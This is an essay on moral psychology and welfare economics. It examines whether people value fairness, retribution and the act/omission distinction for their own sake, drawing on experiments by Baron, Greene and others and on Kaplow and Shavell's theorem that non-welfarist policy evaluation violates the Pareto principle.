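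In all these experiments, neither person had a better claim than the other. When claims differ, many people don't want equality. The largest study of this, with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, is *Fairness Across the World* by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026. According to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, each participant made a real decision, as an outsider, about whether to redistribute money between two people who had done a task. One had more money because of either better performance or a lottery win, and redistribution sometimes had a cost.

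Someone who values fairness only because it increases welfare should care a lot about the cost, because it leaves less money for everyone. She should not care whether the richer worker won the money or earned it, since it does him the same good either way. Rewarding good work can encourage more of it, but these workers had already finished.

The participants did nearly the opposite, giving substantially more weight to the source of the inequality than to the cost of redistribution. On average, they accepted inequality more readily if it came from performance. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of choice, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans and Norwegians disagreed about what was fair but gave about the same weight to efficiency, and that fairness counted for much more than efficiency in both countries. These results fit an ultimate goal of people getting what they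 are due, but not a simple goal of equal shares.

Views about what people are due differ between countries. The view that inequality is justified by merit but not by luck is most common in the West. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that people in China and India were much more willing to accept inequality due to luck, and that most of them opposed redistributing what someone had gained by chance. The researchers call it libertarian to accept both kinds of inequality. Some people who hold this view may think a lottery winner is entitled to his prize, in which case their view is a constraint against taking other people's property. But others may just be reluctant to interfere, since they could leave the money in place by doing nothing.

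Self-interest probably plays some part in these views. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in richer countries, and richer people within countries, are more meritocratic. The belief that people deserve what they earn is convenient for the rich. The outsiders in the experiment gained nothing by acting on that belief, but they may have formed it in circumstances where it benefited them.

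People also apply different standards to children. Cappelen, Falch and colleagues, in *Acceptance of Inequality Between Children*, found that adults in Shanghai and Norway accepted less inequality between children than between adults, and more as the children got older. This would make sense if people think that responsibility increases with age, or that getting less than their friends hurts children more than it hurts adults.

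### Voting against a policy that does more good than harm

Baron and Jurney tested what people would give up for fairness and rights. They asked people whether each of six proposed policies would do more good than harm, and then whether they would vote for it. The proposals included compulsory vaccination against a very contagious flu, an end to lawsuits against obstetricians, and a 100 per cent tax on petrol to reduce global warming.

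According to Baron, 39 per cent of the participants in one study would vote for the fuel tax. Of those who would vote against it, 48 per cent thought that it would do more good than harm. That is about 29 per cent of everybody (0.61 × 0.48), who would vote down a policy that they considered beneficial. These participants gave the following reasons, and could give more than one:

| Reason for voting against a beneficial tax | Share who gave it |
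| --- | --- |
| It would distribute the costs unfairly | 85% |
| It would make some group worse off than before | 75% |
| It would take away a choice that people ought to have | 35% |

The simplest alternative explanation is selfishness. Someone who drives a lot may think the tax is good for the world and still not want to pay it, and "unfair" is a more respectable reason than "expensive". The participants also picked these reasons from a list, which makes it easy to agree with all of them. However, Baron reports that the reasons appeared in free answers too, and that they correlated with opposition among people who thought the reforms were improvements. Nobody said that the tax would set a bad precedent, an objection we would expect from someone worried about remote consequences.

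The reasons fit different ways of holding a value. Someone who thinks the costs fall unfairly may have fairness as an ultimate goal, which she considers when she votes but not when a researcher asks about "good" and "harm". Someone who objects that the tax makes a group worse off seems to have a constraint against harming some people to help others. The objection about choice could reflect a goal of giving people as many choices as possible, or a constraint against the state taking this one away, even to protect others. Baron notes that rights were more prominent in the other cases.

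Some evidence supports the constraint. Among people who thought the reforms beneficial, fewer would vote to repeal a reform already in force than would vote against introducing it. Someone who compared only the distributions with and without the tax should prefer the same one whichever came first, so the participants seem to have cared about who would lose from the change.

### The island of bean and wheat growers

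In an experiment with 24 students, Baron separated the wish for equality from the reluctance to harm anyone. Each student imagined being president of a small island where half the people grow beans and half grow wheat. The two groups are equally needy and deserving. The island's only trading partner makes a series of final offers, and the president accepts or declines each one. The table shows two sets of offers, with average yearly incomes.

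| | If the president declines | If the president accepts | Most common response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giving up equality | Both groups earn $30,000 | Bean growers earn $40,000, wheat growers between $20,000 and $40,000 | Accept only if the wheat growers lose nothing (10 of 24) |
| Creating equality | Bean growers earn $40,000, wheat growers between $20,000 and $30,000 | Both groups earn $30,000 | Decline every offer (11 of 24) |

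In the first set, one offer cost each wheat grower $1,000 and gained each bean grower $10,000. A president who wanted the highest total income would accept it, but the most common response was to refuse. The second set suggests that this was not from a wish for equality. Its first offer took $10,000 from each of the richer bean growers and gave $10,000 to each of the poorer wheat growers, which made everyone equal and left the total unchanged. The money would probably do more good in the wheat growers' hands, yet eleven students refused. They were apparently following a constraint against making any group worse off.

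Some of the students did value equality a little. Baron repeated the experiment with $5,000 added to every wheat grower's income, so most of the offers no longer involved equal incomes. On average, students then needed about $1,000 less to accept a change that favoured the bean growers, and would give up about $1,000 less for one that favoured the wheat growers. So equality was worth roughly $1,000 to them, much less than the rule against harm was.

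A welfarist explanation is still possible, because the students may have thought that losing money hurts more than gaining it helps. Baron didn't test this. That belief could easily explain why they refused an even exchange of $10,000. It is a less plausible reason to refuse a loss of $1,000 for a gain of $10,000, since the loss would have to hurt more than ten times as much, dollar for dollar. The students might also have worried that the group that lost out would cause trouble, which the story didn't rule out.

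Baron once ran into the same attitude when he had almost persuaded someone that the United States should abolish its sugar quotas to help poor families on plantations in Jamaica and the Philippines. Then he mentioned that a much smaller number of American sugar workers would lose their jobs, and the person changed their mind. The reform would have reduced inequality, so a concern for equality does not explain the objection.

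### Compensation for victims of people and of nature

An injured person needs the same help whether another person or a storm caused the injury. To test whether people compensate both kinds of injury equally, Baron asked 32 students to act as executors of a millionaire's estate and pay up to $100,000 to victims of misfortune. One victim had hurt his back by tripping over a rock. Either a rainstorm had rolled the rock onto the pavement, or a construction crew had left it there in breach of safety rules. Other victims had gone blind from an infection or lost their jobs.

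Of the 32 students, 16 paid the same whatever the cause, and 15 of the others usually paid more when people were to blame. In a survey of 93 people, including retired judges and economists, 58 per cent of those who answered the relevant questions gave less for a natural injury than for one caused by a company. None gave more for the natural injury.

Baron had ruled out the obvious benefits in the experiment with the estate. The victims never learned what caused the injury, so a human cause could not have upset them more. The people responsible never learned of the injury, so the payments could not deter or shame them. It also made no significant difference whether the authorities had already caught and punished them, which counts against the idea that students used the payments as a substitute for punishment.

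The larger payments don't fit a means to welfare, and they don't fit fairness in the sense of treating equal needs equally, since a man blinded by a mosquito got less than a man blinded by a dirty kitchen. They might fit an ultimate goal of putting wrongs right, but it is odd that a stranger's estate should owe more to the victim of a wrong it had nothing to do with. One student justified paying less for the storm because "no one is at fault", which would be a good reason not to fine anyone. Some students seem to have applied a rule about what wrongdoers owe to a case where no wrongdoer was paying. The result is not evidence for a constraint, since the money doesn't restrict anyone's conduct.

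### Risking one death to prevent two

The best-known evidence that people have a constraint against causing harm comes from a 1990 vaccination study by Ritov and Baron. Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. The researchers asked participants for the highest risk of death from the vaccine they would accept.

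A parent who only wants the child to live should accept any vaccine with a risk of death below 10 in 10,000. Most participants set their limit well below 9, and the average limit in this reluctant group was about 5. So a typical reluctant parent would refuse a vaccine with a risk of 6 in 10,000 and leave the child with a risk of 10 in 10,000, which adds 4 deaths for every 10,000 children. Participants gave similar answers when they imagined setting policy for a large number of children, so fear for their own child doesn't fully explain the reluctance. Baron also cites studies linking this reluctance to mothers' resistance to the real vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus.

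The participants evidently did not treat the rule against causing death as absolute, or they would have refused any vaccine that could kill. An average of 5 means that a death from the vaccine counted about twice as much as a death from flu. This could reflect either a threshold constraint or an ordinary goal with a double penalty for deaths that one causes, and the average doesn't show which. The average may also combine a few people who would accept almost no risk with others who would accept nearly 10.

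Some participants said they would be responsible for deaths caused by the vaccine, but less responsible, or not at all, for deaths caused by failing to vaccinate. This could be a moral judgement about what is permissible. But a parent may also avoid the vaccine to protect herself from the terrible guilt she expects to feel if it kills her child. To remove this motive, a researcher could tell participants that nobody will ever know whether the flu or the vaccine caused a death.

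The vaccination study also doesn't show whether people who refuse the vaccine have a constraint against killing or an ultimate goal of having as few killings as possible. Flu deaths are not killings by anyone, so someone with that goal would also refuse the vaccine, because refusing leads to no killings. A better test would use two risks that people are responsible for. Suppose a careless laboratory has contaminated the water supply, which will kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and an antidote would prevent these deaths but kill 5 in every 10,000. Someone who wants as few killings as possible would give the antidote, while someone with a constraint against killing might still refuse.

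In another study, Spranca, Minsk and Baron kept the outcome the same. They told people about John, a tennis player who knows his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper and wants to make him ill before a match. In one ending, John recommends a salad dressing that contains cayenne. In the other, the opponent orders the dressing before John can recommend it, and John says nothing. Of 33 people, 10 thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and the other 23 thought his behavior was equally bad in both endings. Since his intention and the result were the same in both, the 10 cared about whether he acted.

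### Values that people say they will not trade

The reluctant parents were willing to trade one risk against another, but a person with a protected value says she will not trade it for anything. For example, she might say that no benefit, however large, could justify cutting down a certain ancient forest.

She could refuse for any of three reasons, so even her refusal doesn't prove that she holds an ultimate value. She may believe that the forest protects her village from floods and that no sum of money would make up for the lives lost without it. The forest would then be a means, and she should agree to fell it once a dam protects the village equally well. She may instead want as much ancient forest as possible to survive, which is a goal. Or she may think that nobody may destroy such a forest for any reason, which is a constraint.

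Offering her more money can't distinguish between these, since she refuses it in all three cases. A researcher would do better to offer her more forest. Suppose that felling one hectare would make a firebreak and save ten. She should agree if she wants as much forest as possible to survive, and refuse if she regards felling as forbidden. Her answers about the dam and the firebreak together would show how she holds the value, provided that she finds both scenarios believable.

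She may also be exaggerating. Saying "never" is a good way to bargain and to show her neighbours what kind of person she is. People who say that nothing could justify putting a child's life at risk still drive their children to the cinema. They may think such a small risk doesn't count, or they may not have thought about it, and some of them may withdraw the claim once they do. A researcher can reduce the incentive to exaggerate by asking in private about a specific trade, with a small loss and a very large gain. The island experiment didn't test this, because the gain to the bean growers was always $10,000. We don't know whether the students who refused to take $1,000 from a wheat grower would have refused to take $1 if it had made every bean grower rich.

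## Whether a value that passes the tests is ultimate or a rule applied too widely

Most of the students who governed Baron's imaginary island would not let one group lose a little so that the other could gain a lot. *Do no harm* (Baron, 1996) reports a later version of the experiment that tested whether they thought the loss would matter more than the gain. The students who rejected such offers judged that the large gain would affect the winners more than the small loss would affect the losers. In a related study, many people would not recommend a vaccine that greatly reduced deaths in one group and slightly increased them in another group of the same size. No test could show who belonged to which group, so everyone would have been safer with the vaccine.

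These people kept to a rule against harming some to help others, even when breaking it would clearly do more good. We would expect this if the rule were an ultimate value for them. But Baron thinks they have learned a rule that is usually useful and are mistakenly applying it where it isn't, which he calls overgeneralisation.

### How a useful rule spreads too far

Suppose a boy twists his little brother's arm, and his parents tell him not to hurt people. They only need him to stop twisting arms, but a general rule is more useful, and other people will like a child who follows it. The parents make up the rule on the spot, so nobody has considered all the cases it covers. They are also more likely to teach such a lesson after he harms someone than after he fails to help, so he hears more about harmful acts than harmful omissions.

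The boy then becomes attached to the rule, whether or not he knows the reason for it. Baron draws on Herbert Simon's proposal that people evolved to be docile, meaning ready to accept what others teach them. This would explain why people can be as loyal to a local dress code as to a rule against violence. As an adult, the boy has to vote on compulsory vaccination or a fuel tax, which would hurt some people but do much more good to others. If he has never asked what his rule is for, he may vote no.

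Baron compares this to a mistake the psychologist Max Wertheimer noticed among schoolchildren. Pupils learn that the area of a parallelogram is its base times its height. The formula works because you can cut a triangle off one end and attach it to the other, which makes a rectangle with the same base and height. Some pupils then use the formula for shapes that look roughly similar. For a trapezoid 4 cm high with parallel sides of 6 cm and 4 cm, they might multiply 6 by 4 and get 24 square centimetres, when the right answer is 20. They also fail to use the formula where it works, for example on a long parallelogram turned on its side. Wertheimer thought they had learned the formula without understanding it. For Baron, understanding a formula means remembering what it is for and why it works. A pupil who remembers the rectangle will notice that she can't make one out of a trapezoid in the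 same way.

Retribution could have a similar history. "An eye for an eye" was originally a reform that kept feuds from escalating. People now apply the same idea to a company whose vaccine killed a child, even though the company wasn't negligent, and punishing it probably does harm. Baron also suggests that children find retribution easier to understand than deterrence. The two usually lead to the same punishment, so someone who understands deterrence rarely has reason to correct someone who doesn't.

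He explains the distinction between acts and omissions in the same way. People who do harm usually intend it more than people who merely let it happen, so it is usually right to blame them more. But some people still blame them more when the intention is the same, as with the tennis player and the cayenne pepper. The distinction also helps keep responsibilities clear. If employees kept solving other departments' problems, nobody would know who was in charge of what, so it can be better not to help. But few people gave this reason when Baron and his colleagues asked about the tennis player, and one person said only that he "doesn't plant the seed, he just lets it grow".

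Baron admits there is little direct evidence about how people acquire such rules. The indirect evidence is that people's judgements vary a lot. Indian students were more likely than American ones to say that a compatible donor must give bone marrow to a stranger on the other side of the world, while Americans thought the duty became much stronger if the patient was a cousin. The share of people who judge an omission less harshly than an equally harmful act ranges from zero to over 90 per cent, depending on the case. It was zero when the person who failed to prevent a crime had helped to plan it. Baron concludes that the distinction is one rule competing with others and not a necessary part of morality. But an ultimate value can also compete with others. Someone may value not killing for its own sake and still blame a man who failed to stop a crime he had helped to plan.

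### A mistake or a new value

Overgeneralisation is a claim about where a rule came from, so it doesn't settle whether someone now holds the rule as a means or as an ultimate value. She may be like the pupil, who still wants what the rule was for and follows it because she hasn't noticed that it no longer works. In that case she holds it as a means. But she may have learned the rule in the same way and now care about it whatever it achieves, which makes it an ultimate value for her.

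The comparison with geometry suggests that people would give up an overgeneralised moral rule once they saw that it didn't serve its purpose. A pupil who multiplies the base of a trapezoid by its height wants to know the area, and if she counts the squares inside, she will agree that her answer was wrong. But Baron says that mistakes in mathematics are easy to correct, whereas people become committed to moral rules through their dealings with others. He describes this commitment as "detached" from the rules' original purposes. If that is literally true, people no longer hold the rules for those purposes, and overgeneralisation explains how they came to have an ultimate value. It doesn't show that they lack one. A miser may likewise have first wanted money for what it buys and now want it for its own sake.

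### Whether feelings explain the judgements better

Baron's account doesn't depend on emotion, but emotion is central to Greene's. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene argues that nonconsequentialist judgements come mostly from quick emotional reactions that work like alarms, and that people invent the justifications afterwards. He thinks consequentialist judgements come mostly from slower weighing of good and bad consequences.

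His best-known evidence comes from cases about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people think it acceptable to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but wrong to push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path, which would also kill one and save five. Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such cases. Areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered harming someone at close quarters, and areas associated with reasoning were more active when the harm was more remote.

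Greene, unlike Baron, concludes that people want to punish wrongdoers "as an end in itself". He thinks the urge to punish evolved because punishing cheats helped groups to cooperate. Evolution could have done this by making people want cooperation and recognise punishment as a way to get it, or by giving them a direct desire to punish. Greene thinks the desire is direct, just as people eat because they are hungry, not because they have worked out that food will help them spread their genes.

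He adds that people punish mainly because they find it satisfying. But people usually find it satisfying to get what they want, so this doesn't show that they want only the pleasure and punish as a means to it. Someone who wanted only the feeling should be just as happy with a pill that produced it while the offender went free.

The evidence that anger drives punishment is fairly good. In a study by Kahneman and colleagues that Greene cites, people read about companies that had harmed someone. Their average outrage at each case correlated almost perfectly with the average punishment they chose (r = 0.98). Other experiments suggest that a feeling can produce a moral judgement with no value behind it. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust when they read a particular word, such as "often". Some then read about a student representative who often picked topics of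 broad interest for discussion. Many thought he had done something slightly wrong, and one explained that "it just seems like he's up to something". Presumably none of them valued avoiding such topics, either as a means or for its own sake.

Other parts of Greene's case are weaker. He predicted that people who approved of harming someone at close quarters would answer more slowly, because they had to overcome their feelings first. *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker 2009) shows that the apparent delay came largely from including cases such as hiring a rapist, which almost everyone rejected at once. Without these cases, Greene's team found no reliable difference. Berker still thinks the brain scans support something like Greene's theory. *Deontology Defended* (Heinzelmann 2018) argues that it is at least as plausible that emotion determines all moral judgements, including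 consequentialist ones.

But even if Greene is right about emotion, we can't infer from that whether a value is ultimate. A mother may comfort her child out of strong feeling and not as a means to anything else.

### What would make such a rule a mistake

Psychologists use the word "heuristic" for a mental shortcut that usually gives a good enough answer. One such shortcut is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works, but after a plane crash it can make flying seem more dangerous than driving. A moral heuristic would be a similar shortcut for questions of right and wrong. "Keep your promises" is usually good advice, but following it would be wrong if keeping a promise to meet a friend for lunch meant leaving an injured child by the road.

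Berker objects that we can only call a shortcut unreliable if we know the right answer. We know it in most of the standard examples about logic and probability, but in ethics the right answer is in dispute. Someone who calls retribution a heuristic for preventing crime has already assumed that punishment should prevent crime. A retributivist could just as easily say that maximising welfare is a heuristic for giving people what they deserve. Berker adds that consequentialists probably use shortcuts too, since nobody works out all the effects of an action. And some shortcuts never fail, such as adding up a number's digits to tell whether it is divisible by three.

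This objection is serious for anyone who wants to show that retribution is wrong. It matters less if we only want to know what a person values, because we can use her own aims as the standard. If she wants punishment in order to prevent crime, she makes a mistake when she punishes someone and prevents none, whatever the truth about morality. She isn't making that mistake if she has no such aim.

### Baron's argument about which norms to endorse

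Baron does offer a standard for judging rules, and he defends it without relying on moral intuitions. He asks what reason anyone has to endorse a norm, in the sense of urging other people to follow it. His argument in the 1994 article goes roughly like this:

1. The point of endorsing a norm is to get other people to follow it.
2. We have reason to do this only if it helps to achieve our goals, whether selfish or altruistic.
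3. When we decide which norms to endorse, we have to set aside the norms we already accept and the goals that come from them. Otherwise we assume the answer.
4. Our remaining goals will be best achieved if people choose whatever has the best consequences for those goals.
5. So we have reason to endorse norms aimed at consequences, and no reason to endorse any others.

For example, a girl has a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from a disease, and a vaccine would replace it with a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying from side effects. She wants to live, so she has reason to want her doctor to follow a norm of vaccinating. If the doctor refuses because he objects to causing deaths but not to allowing them, he doubles her risk. Everyone is in her position at some time, so everyone has reason to discourage this objection. Baron calls this a Golden Rule argument, after Hare.

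The third step matters most, and it has some merit. A woman who wants to ban euthanasia doesn't give anyone a reason to agree by saying that she disapproves of it. In *Do no harm*, Baron describes moral norms as advice and makes the same point about public nudity. Someone who dislikes it can campaign against nude beaches, but people who don't share his dislike have no reason to listen. Advice gives them a reason to listen when it comes from concern for what they themselves want.

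However, suppose a woman wants, for its own sake, never to kill an innocent person, even to save two others. The third step removes this goal because it comes from a moral norm. She is left with her concern for her own life and for what other people want, which a norm aimed at consequences will obviously serve best, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. Baron could reply that keeping the goal would assume the opposite conclusion. That seems right, but it means that neither starting point is neutral. His argument should persuade people who are willing to set aside the goals they got from their norms when judging those norms, though it gives the woman no reason to do so.

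It is also unclear why altruism survives the third step. Many people learned to care about strangers from the same parents who taught them not to hurt anyone. Baron answers that moral intuitions concern how people behave, regardless of what those people want, whereas altruism is a concern for what they want. The distinction is clear, but it separates constraints on behaviour from concern for outcomes, and Baron and his opponents already disagree about whether constraints matter in themselves.

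The argument also depends on what people desire. Baron accepts that if people had a nonmoral goal of not doing harm through their actions, we would have reason to endorse a norm that respected it. He doubts they have one. But if Greene is right that the desire to punish is like hunger, it doesn't come from a norm, and the third step gives no reason to remove it. Baron even says we might want to count the satisfaction people get from seeing punishment inflicted.

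The argument is weaker against fairness as a goal than against constraints. Baron lets people judge overall outcomes, including how well each person's goals are achieved compared with everyone else's. A woman who thinks an equal outcome is better in itself can therefore choose it and still be a consequentialist by his definition. Even where the argument succeeds, it is about what people should endorse, so it cannot rule out that the doctor holds his scruple for its own sake.

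### Reflection as the deciding test

The example of the pupil with the trapezoid suggests a way to tell the two kinds of people apart. We can explain what the rule was for, show that it no longer serves that purpose, and see whether the person gives it up.

Suppose a manager insists on punishing every employee who breaks a safety rule. A researcher could first ask her what the punishments are for. He could then show her two cases side by side, one in which a punishment would make the factory safer and one in which the factory has already closed and the punishment would change nothing. He should give her time to think, and ask her again a week later about some new cases. Her answers could follow three patterns:

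| Where punishment still prevents accidents | Where it prevents nothing | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Still punishes | Stops punishing | She held the rule as a means and had applied it too widely |
| Still punishes | Still punishes | She holds it at least partly for its own sake |
| Becomes reluctant to punish | Becomes reluctant to punish | Something she learned has made her doubt the rule itself |

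The last pattern is a reason to include the case where the rule still works. Greene says that understanding where his retributive impulses come from makes him less inclined to give them moral authority. He may have revised an ultimate value, like the woman who learns where her wish for revenge came from. The researcher should therefore tell the manager what safety rules achieve in factories, and leave out theories about how the desire to punish evolved.

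There is some evidence that people give up such rules. Baron reports that a Golden Rule argument largely removed people's bias against vaccination in a 1992 study. This fits his view that they had applied a useful rule too widely. But there is another explanation. The Golden Rule argument draws attention to what the child would want, and a child who wants to live would want the vaccine. Someone with a constraint against endangering people may think it doesn't apply to those who would agree to the risk, just as a surgeon may cut a patient who consents. Ruling this out would require a case in which the person at risk gains nothing and would refuse.

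The evidence on punishment is more mixed. In Baron and Ritov's study of penalties for drug companies, many of the college students said they had never heard the argument that deterrence, not retribution, justifies punishment. Some accepted it and others rejected it, and students who already knew the argument were divided in much the same way. Those who had never thought of deterrence can hardly have been consciously punishing in order to deter. Students who rejected the argument are the most likely to value retribution for its own sake, though reading one argument in a questionnaire gives people little chance to reflect.

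Education might encourage the kind of reflection that the test requires. Greene discusses a study by Haidt and colleagues in Brazil and Philadelphia about a son who promises his dying mother he will visit her grave every week, and then doesn't because he is busy. Among adults of low social status, 40 to 87 per cent said this would be wrong even where it was the custom, depending on the city. Among adults of high status, 20 to 28 per cent still said so. Greene thinks educated people are better at controlling their first reactions. But the groups differed in much more than education, and richer families may teach their children different values.

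### What it would mean if people kept to the value

If someone understands what a rule was for, accepts that it no longer serves that purpose, and still follows it, she isn't making the pupil's mistake. Her behaviour is better evidence for an ultimate value than a removal test alone, but other explanations remain.

Baron, following Hare, gives the example of someone who wonders whether an extramarital affair might be for the best. Like the doctor who never lies to patients, she may not trust herself to recognise exceptions. She may therefore keep her rule against affairs as a means, even if she believes that a few affairs do no harm. A researcher could instead ask her about a stranger's affair that is certain to hurt nobody.

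She may also be defending her pride. Baron notes that people feel they own their moral commitments and may see an attempt to change them as a kind of theft. Letting her think in private, before she has told anyone her first answer, would help. Even then, her stated reasons are weak evidence. In an experiment that Greene describes, shoppers praised the knit of their favourite tights although all the pairs were identical. It is safer to rely on which cases change her mind.

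Suppose a woman has thought all this through and still wants the dying murderer to suffer. She very probably wants it for its own sake, but she may still be wrong to want it. Greene thinks she is. He argues that our desire for retribution exists because it helped our ancestors spread their genes, and that it would be a strange coincidence if wrongdoers also deserved to suffer. Berker replies that our consequentialist inclinations presumably evolved too, so this argument would discredit them as well. Greene also argues that intuitions like the one about the footbridge respond to things that don't matter morally, such as how close we are to the victim. Berker points out that no brain scan can show what matters morally, so Greene has to rely on an intuition of his own.

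Greene himself is unsure how far to take this kind of argument. He asks whether parents should feel uneasy if they learn that they love their own children more than other people's because of shared genes. He doesn't think we should reject everything that evolution produced by accident, and mentions that people love their adopted children, who don't share their genes.

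## Whether giving fairness its own weight can make everyone worse off

Someone who values fairness for its own sake will sometimes give up welfare to get it. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell think this makes fairness a bad guide to policy, because in some cases everyone ends up worse off, including the people a fair rule should protect. In *Fairness Versus Welfare* (2003), a reply to critics of their 2002 book of the same name, they argue that governments should choose laws only by their effects on individuals' well-being and give fairness no weight of its own.

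Kaplow and Shavell use "fairness" in an unusual way. It covers retribution, rights, the sanctity of promises and any other principle that gives some weight to something besides well-being. But it leaves out most views about how to distribute welfare. Someone who gives priority to the worst off needs to know only how well off each person is, so they count her as a welfarist. They also don't object to people using fairness as a rough guide to welfare, for example by penalizing wrongdoers because this deters others.

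### A principle of fairness and a taste for it

Kaplow and Shavell define well-being to include anything that a person values, such as goods and services, the enjoyment of beauty and feelings for other people. It therefore includes what they call tastes for fairness. Some people feel better for knowing that vicious criminals get what they deserve, just as others feel better for a glass of fine wine. An analyst should use research to find out how much that feeling matters to the person who has it, and count it for that much. He should not add anything on the ground that the punishment is right.

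Suppose an extra year in prison would lower a thief's welfare by 1,500 units and deter nobody. In a town where 1,000 people would each gain 2 units from knowing about it, the extra year raises total welfare by 500. In a town where only 500 people would, it lowers the total by 500. An analyst who adds up welfare would impose the extra year only in the first town, while a retributivist who thinks the thief deserves it would impose it in both.

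### When everyone is both driver and victim

Their simplest argument concerns what they call the symmetric case, in which a policy affects everyone identically. For example, each person in a town might be as likely to injure someone with a car as to be injured by one. A negligence rule makes drivers pay for accidents only if they were careless, while strict liability makes them pay for every accident they cause. Some people think negligence is the fairer rule, because only wrongdoers should have to pay.

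Suppose careful driving costs each person 20 a year, and under negligence everyone drives carefully enough to avoid liability. Victims then bear their own accident losses, which average 80 per person. Under strict liability, drivers also skip the trips that aren't worth the risk. Each person loses 5 by skipping those trips, but average accident losses fall to 65. Drivers now compensate victims, but what each person pays as a driver equals what he receives as a victim. An evaluator then gives the fairer rule an extra 15 points.

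| | Negligence | Strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful driving | 20 | 20 |
| Skipped trips | 0 | 5 |
| Accidents | 80 | 65 |
| Total cost to each person | 100 | 90 |
| Points for fairness | 15 | 0 |
| Evaluator's score | −85 | −90 |

The evaluator picks negligence, and everyone loses 10. The 15 points don't make up for this, because nobody in the town receives them.

An evaluator who added only 8 points would choose strict liability here. But in a town where strict liability saved each person 5, she would choose negligence, leaving everyone there 5 worse off. Any bonus, however small, makes everyone worse off in some case. Kaplow and Shavell admit that the conflict between fairness and total welfare is a tautology, given how they define fairness. In the symmetric case, everyone gains or loses the same amount, so a lower total means a loss for each person.

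The result changes if the townspeople themselves have a taste for fairness. Suppose each of them dislikes paying for accidents that were nobody's fault, and this dislike makes strict liability worse for each person by a further 15. Each person's total loss under strict liability is then 105, so Kaplow and Shavell would choose negligence too.

Kaplow and Shavell have always said that hardly any real policy affects everyone alike. They still think the symmetric case, where everyone is affected alike, is decisive, because three well-known tests of moral principles use it. The Golden Rule tells people to treat others as they would want others to treat them. Kant's categorical imperative tells them to act only on principles that they could want everyone to follow. Behind a "veil of ignorance", people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. In *Notions of Fairness Versus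 the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2000) point out that a mighty man could want everyone to follow the principle that might makes right. The tests exclude that principle only if he has to imagine being mighty no more often than anyone else.

This argument is weaker against someone who values fairness for its own sake. Behind the veil, she could prefer the negligence rule even knowing it will cost her 10, whoever she turns out to be. The tests require her to be impartial, but she can be impartial without caring only about welfare. Kant himself thought the islanders should execute their last murderer before they disbanded.

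Kaplow and Shavell also ask to whom we are being fair if everyone is worse off. One answer is the careful driver, who under strict liability would pay for harm that wasn't his fault. He gains from strict liability overall, but he can still have a complaint about that part of it. However, if he would happily accept the whole arrangement, it is hard to see why anyone should insist on the complaint for him.

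### The general theorem

Most policies help some people and hurt others, but Kaplow and Shavell (2001) prove in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* that the conflict doesn't depend on symmetry. Their theorem concerns an evaluator who scores every possible state of society. If her scores depend on anything besides individuals' welfare, and if they are continuous in at least one good, then she will rank some state above another in which everyone is better off. Continuity means, roughly, that a tiny change in how much people have of the good never makes the score jump.

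The proof has four steps:

1. Since the evaluator gives weight to something besides welfare, there must be two states, Fair and Unfair, that are equally good for every individual but have different scores. For example, wrongdoers in Fair compensate their victims. In Unfair they pay fines that cost them just as much, and social insurance looks after the victims just as well. Say that Fair scores 100 and Unfair scores 85.
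2. Now suppose that Unfair becomes slightly cheaper to administer, and everyone receives a penny from the savings. Call the result Unfair-II. Everyone is better off in Unfair-II than in Unfair, and therefore better off than in Fair.
3. By continuity, a small enough gain raises the score by less than the gap of 15 points. If a penny raises it by 0.01, Unfair-II scores 85.01. If a penny raises it by more than 15, a smaller sum will do.
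4. The evaluator therefore still ranks Fair above Unfair-II, although everyone is better off in Unfair-II.

In symbols, let W be the score and let g = W(Fair) − W(Unfair) > 0. Because W is continuous, there is some ε > 0 such that giving everyone ε in Unfair raises the score by less than g. The new state still scores lower than Fair, but everyone prefers it to Fair.

The theorem uses the weak Pareto principle, which applies only when everyone gains. The children who threw away a spare item to keep two people equal did not violate it, because only one of those people could have had the item. They violated a stronger version, under which an option is better if someone gains and nobody loses.

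Conflicts may also be rare. The theorem shows only that an evaluator of this kind would choose to make everyone worse off in at least one possible case, which may never arise.

### Ways around the proof

Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, gives two assumptions that a defender of fairness could reject. One is continuity. Suppose an evaluator judges by welfare first and uses fairness only to break ties. Everyone is equally well off in Fair and Unfair, so she ranks Fair higher, but the extra penny in Unfair-II is enough to make her rank it above Fair. She gives fairness some weight and never makes everyone worse off. Kaplow and Shavell say they would not take such a notion of fairness seriously, and most people who care about fairness would probably agree.

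Chang's more interesting proposal treats the fairest outcome as a right that people can waive. Fairness then normally outweighs welfare, but not if everyone prefers something else. The townspeople would all waive their right to the negligence rule and take strict liability. The legal scholar Richard Craswell suggested a similar hybrid, in which we follow our theory of fairness unless that would make everyone worse off.

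Kaplow and Shavell reply that hybrids of this kind can rank options in a circle. These numbers, which are invented, show how:

| Policy | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 10 | Completely fair |
| B | 9 | 13 | Somewhat unfair |
| C | 11 | 11 | Very unfair |

A is better than B, because it is fairer and Ann would lose from a change to B. B is better than C, because it is fairer and Ben would lose from a change to C. But C is better than A, because Ann and Ben would both gain from a change to C. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the hybrid isn't really a theory, since nobody can tell from it which option to choose.

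Someone who thinks in terms of waivable rights can avoid the circle by asking what Ann and Ben are entitled to. If A is available, they are entitled to A, and both will give it up for C. If only B and C are available, they are entitled to B, and Ben won't give it up. The choice between B and C then depends on whether A is available, even though nobody ends up with A. This violates independence, the other assumption Chang rejects, which requires that adding or removing a third option not change the ranking of two others. Kaplow and Shavell call Chang's position absurd, but it seems normal for bargains. A tenant might accept £1,000 to leave if she would otherwise have to leave with nothing, but refuse it if she had a right to stay.

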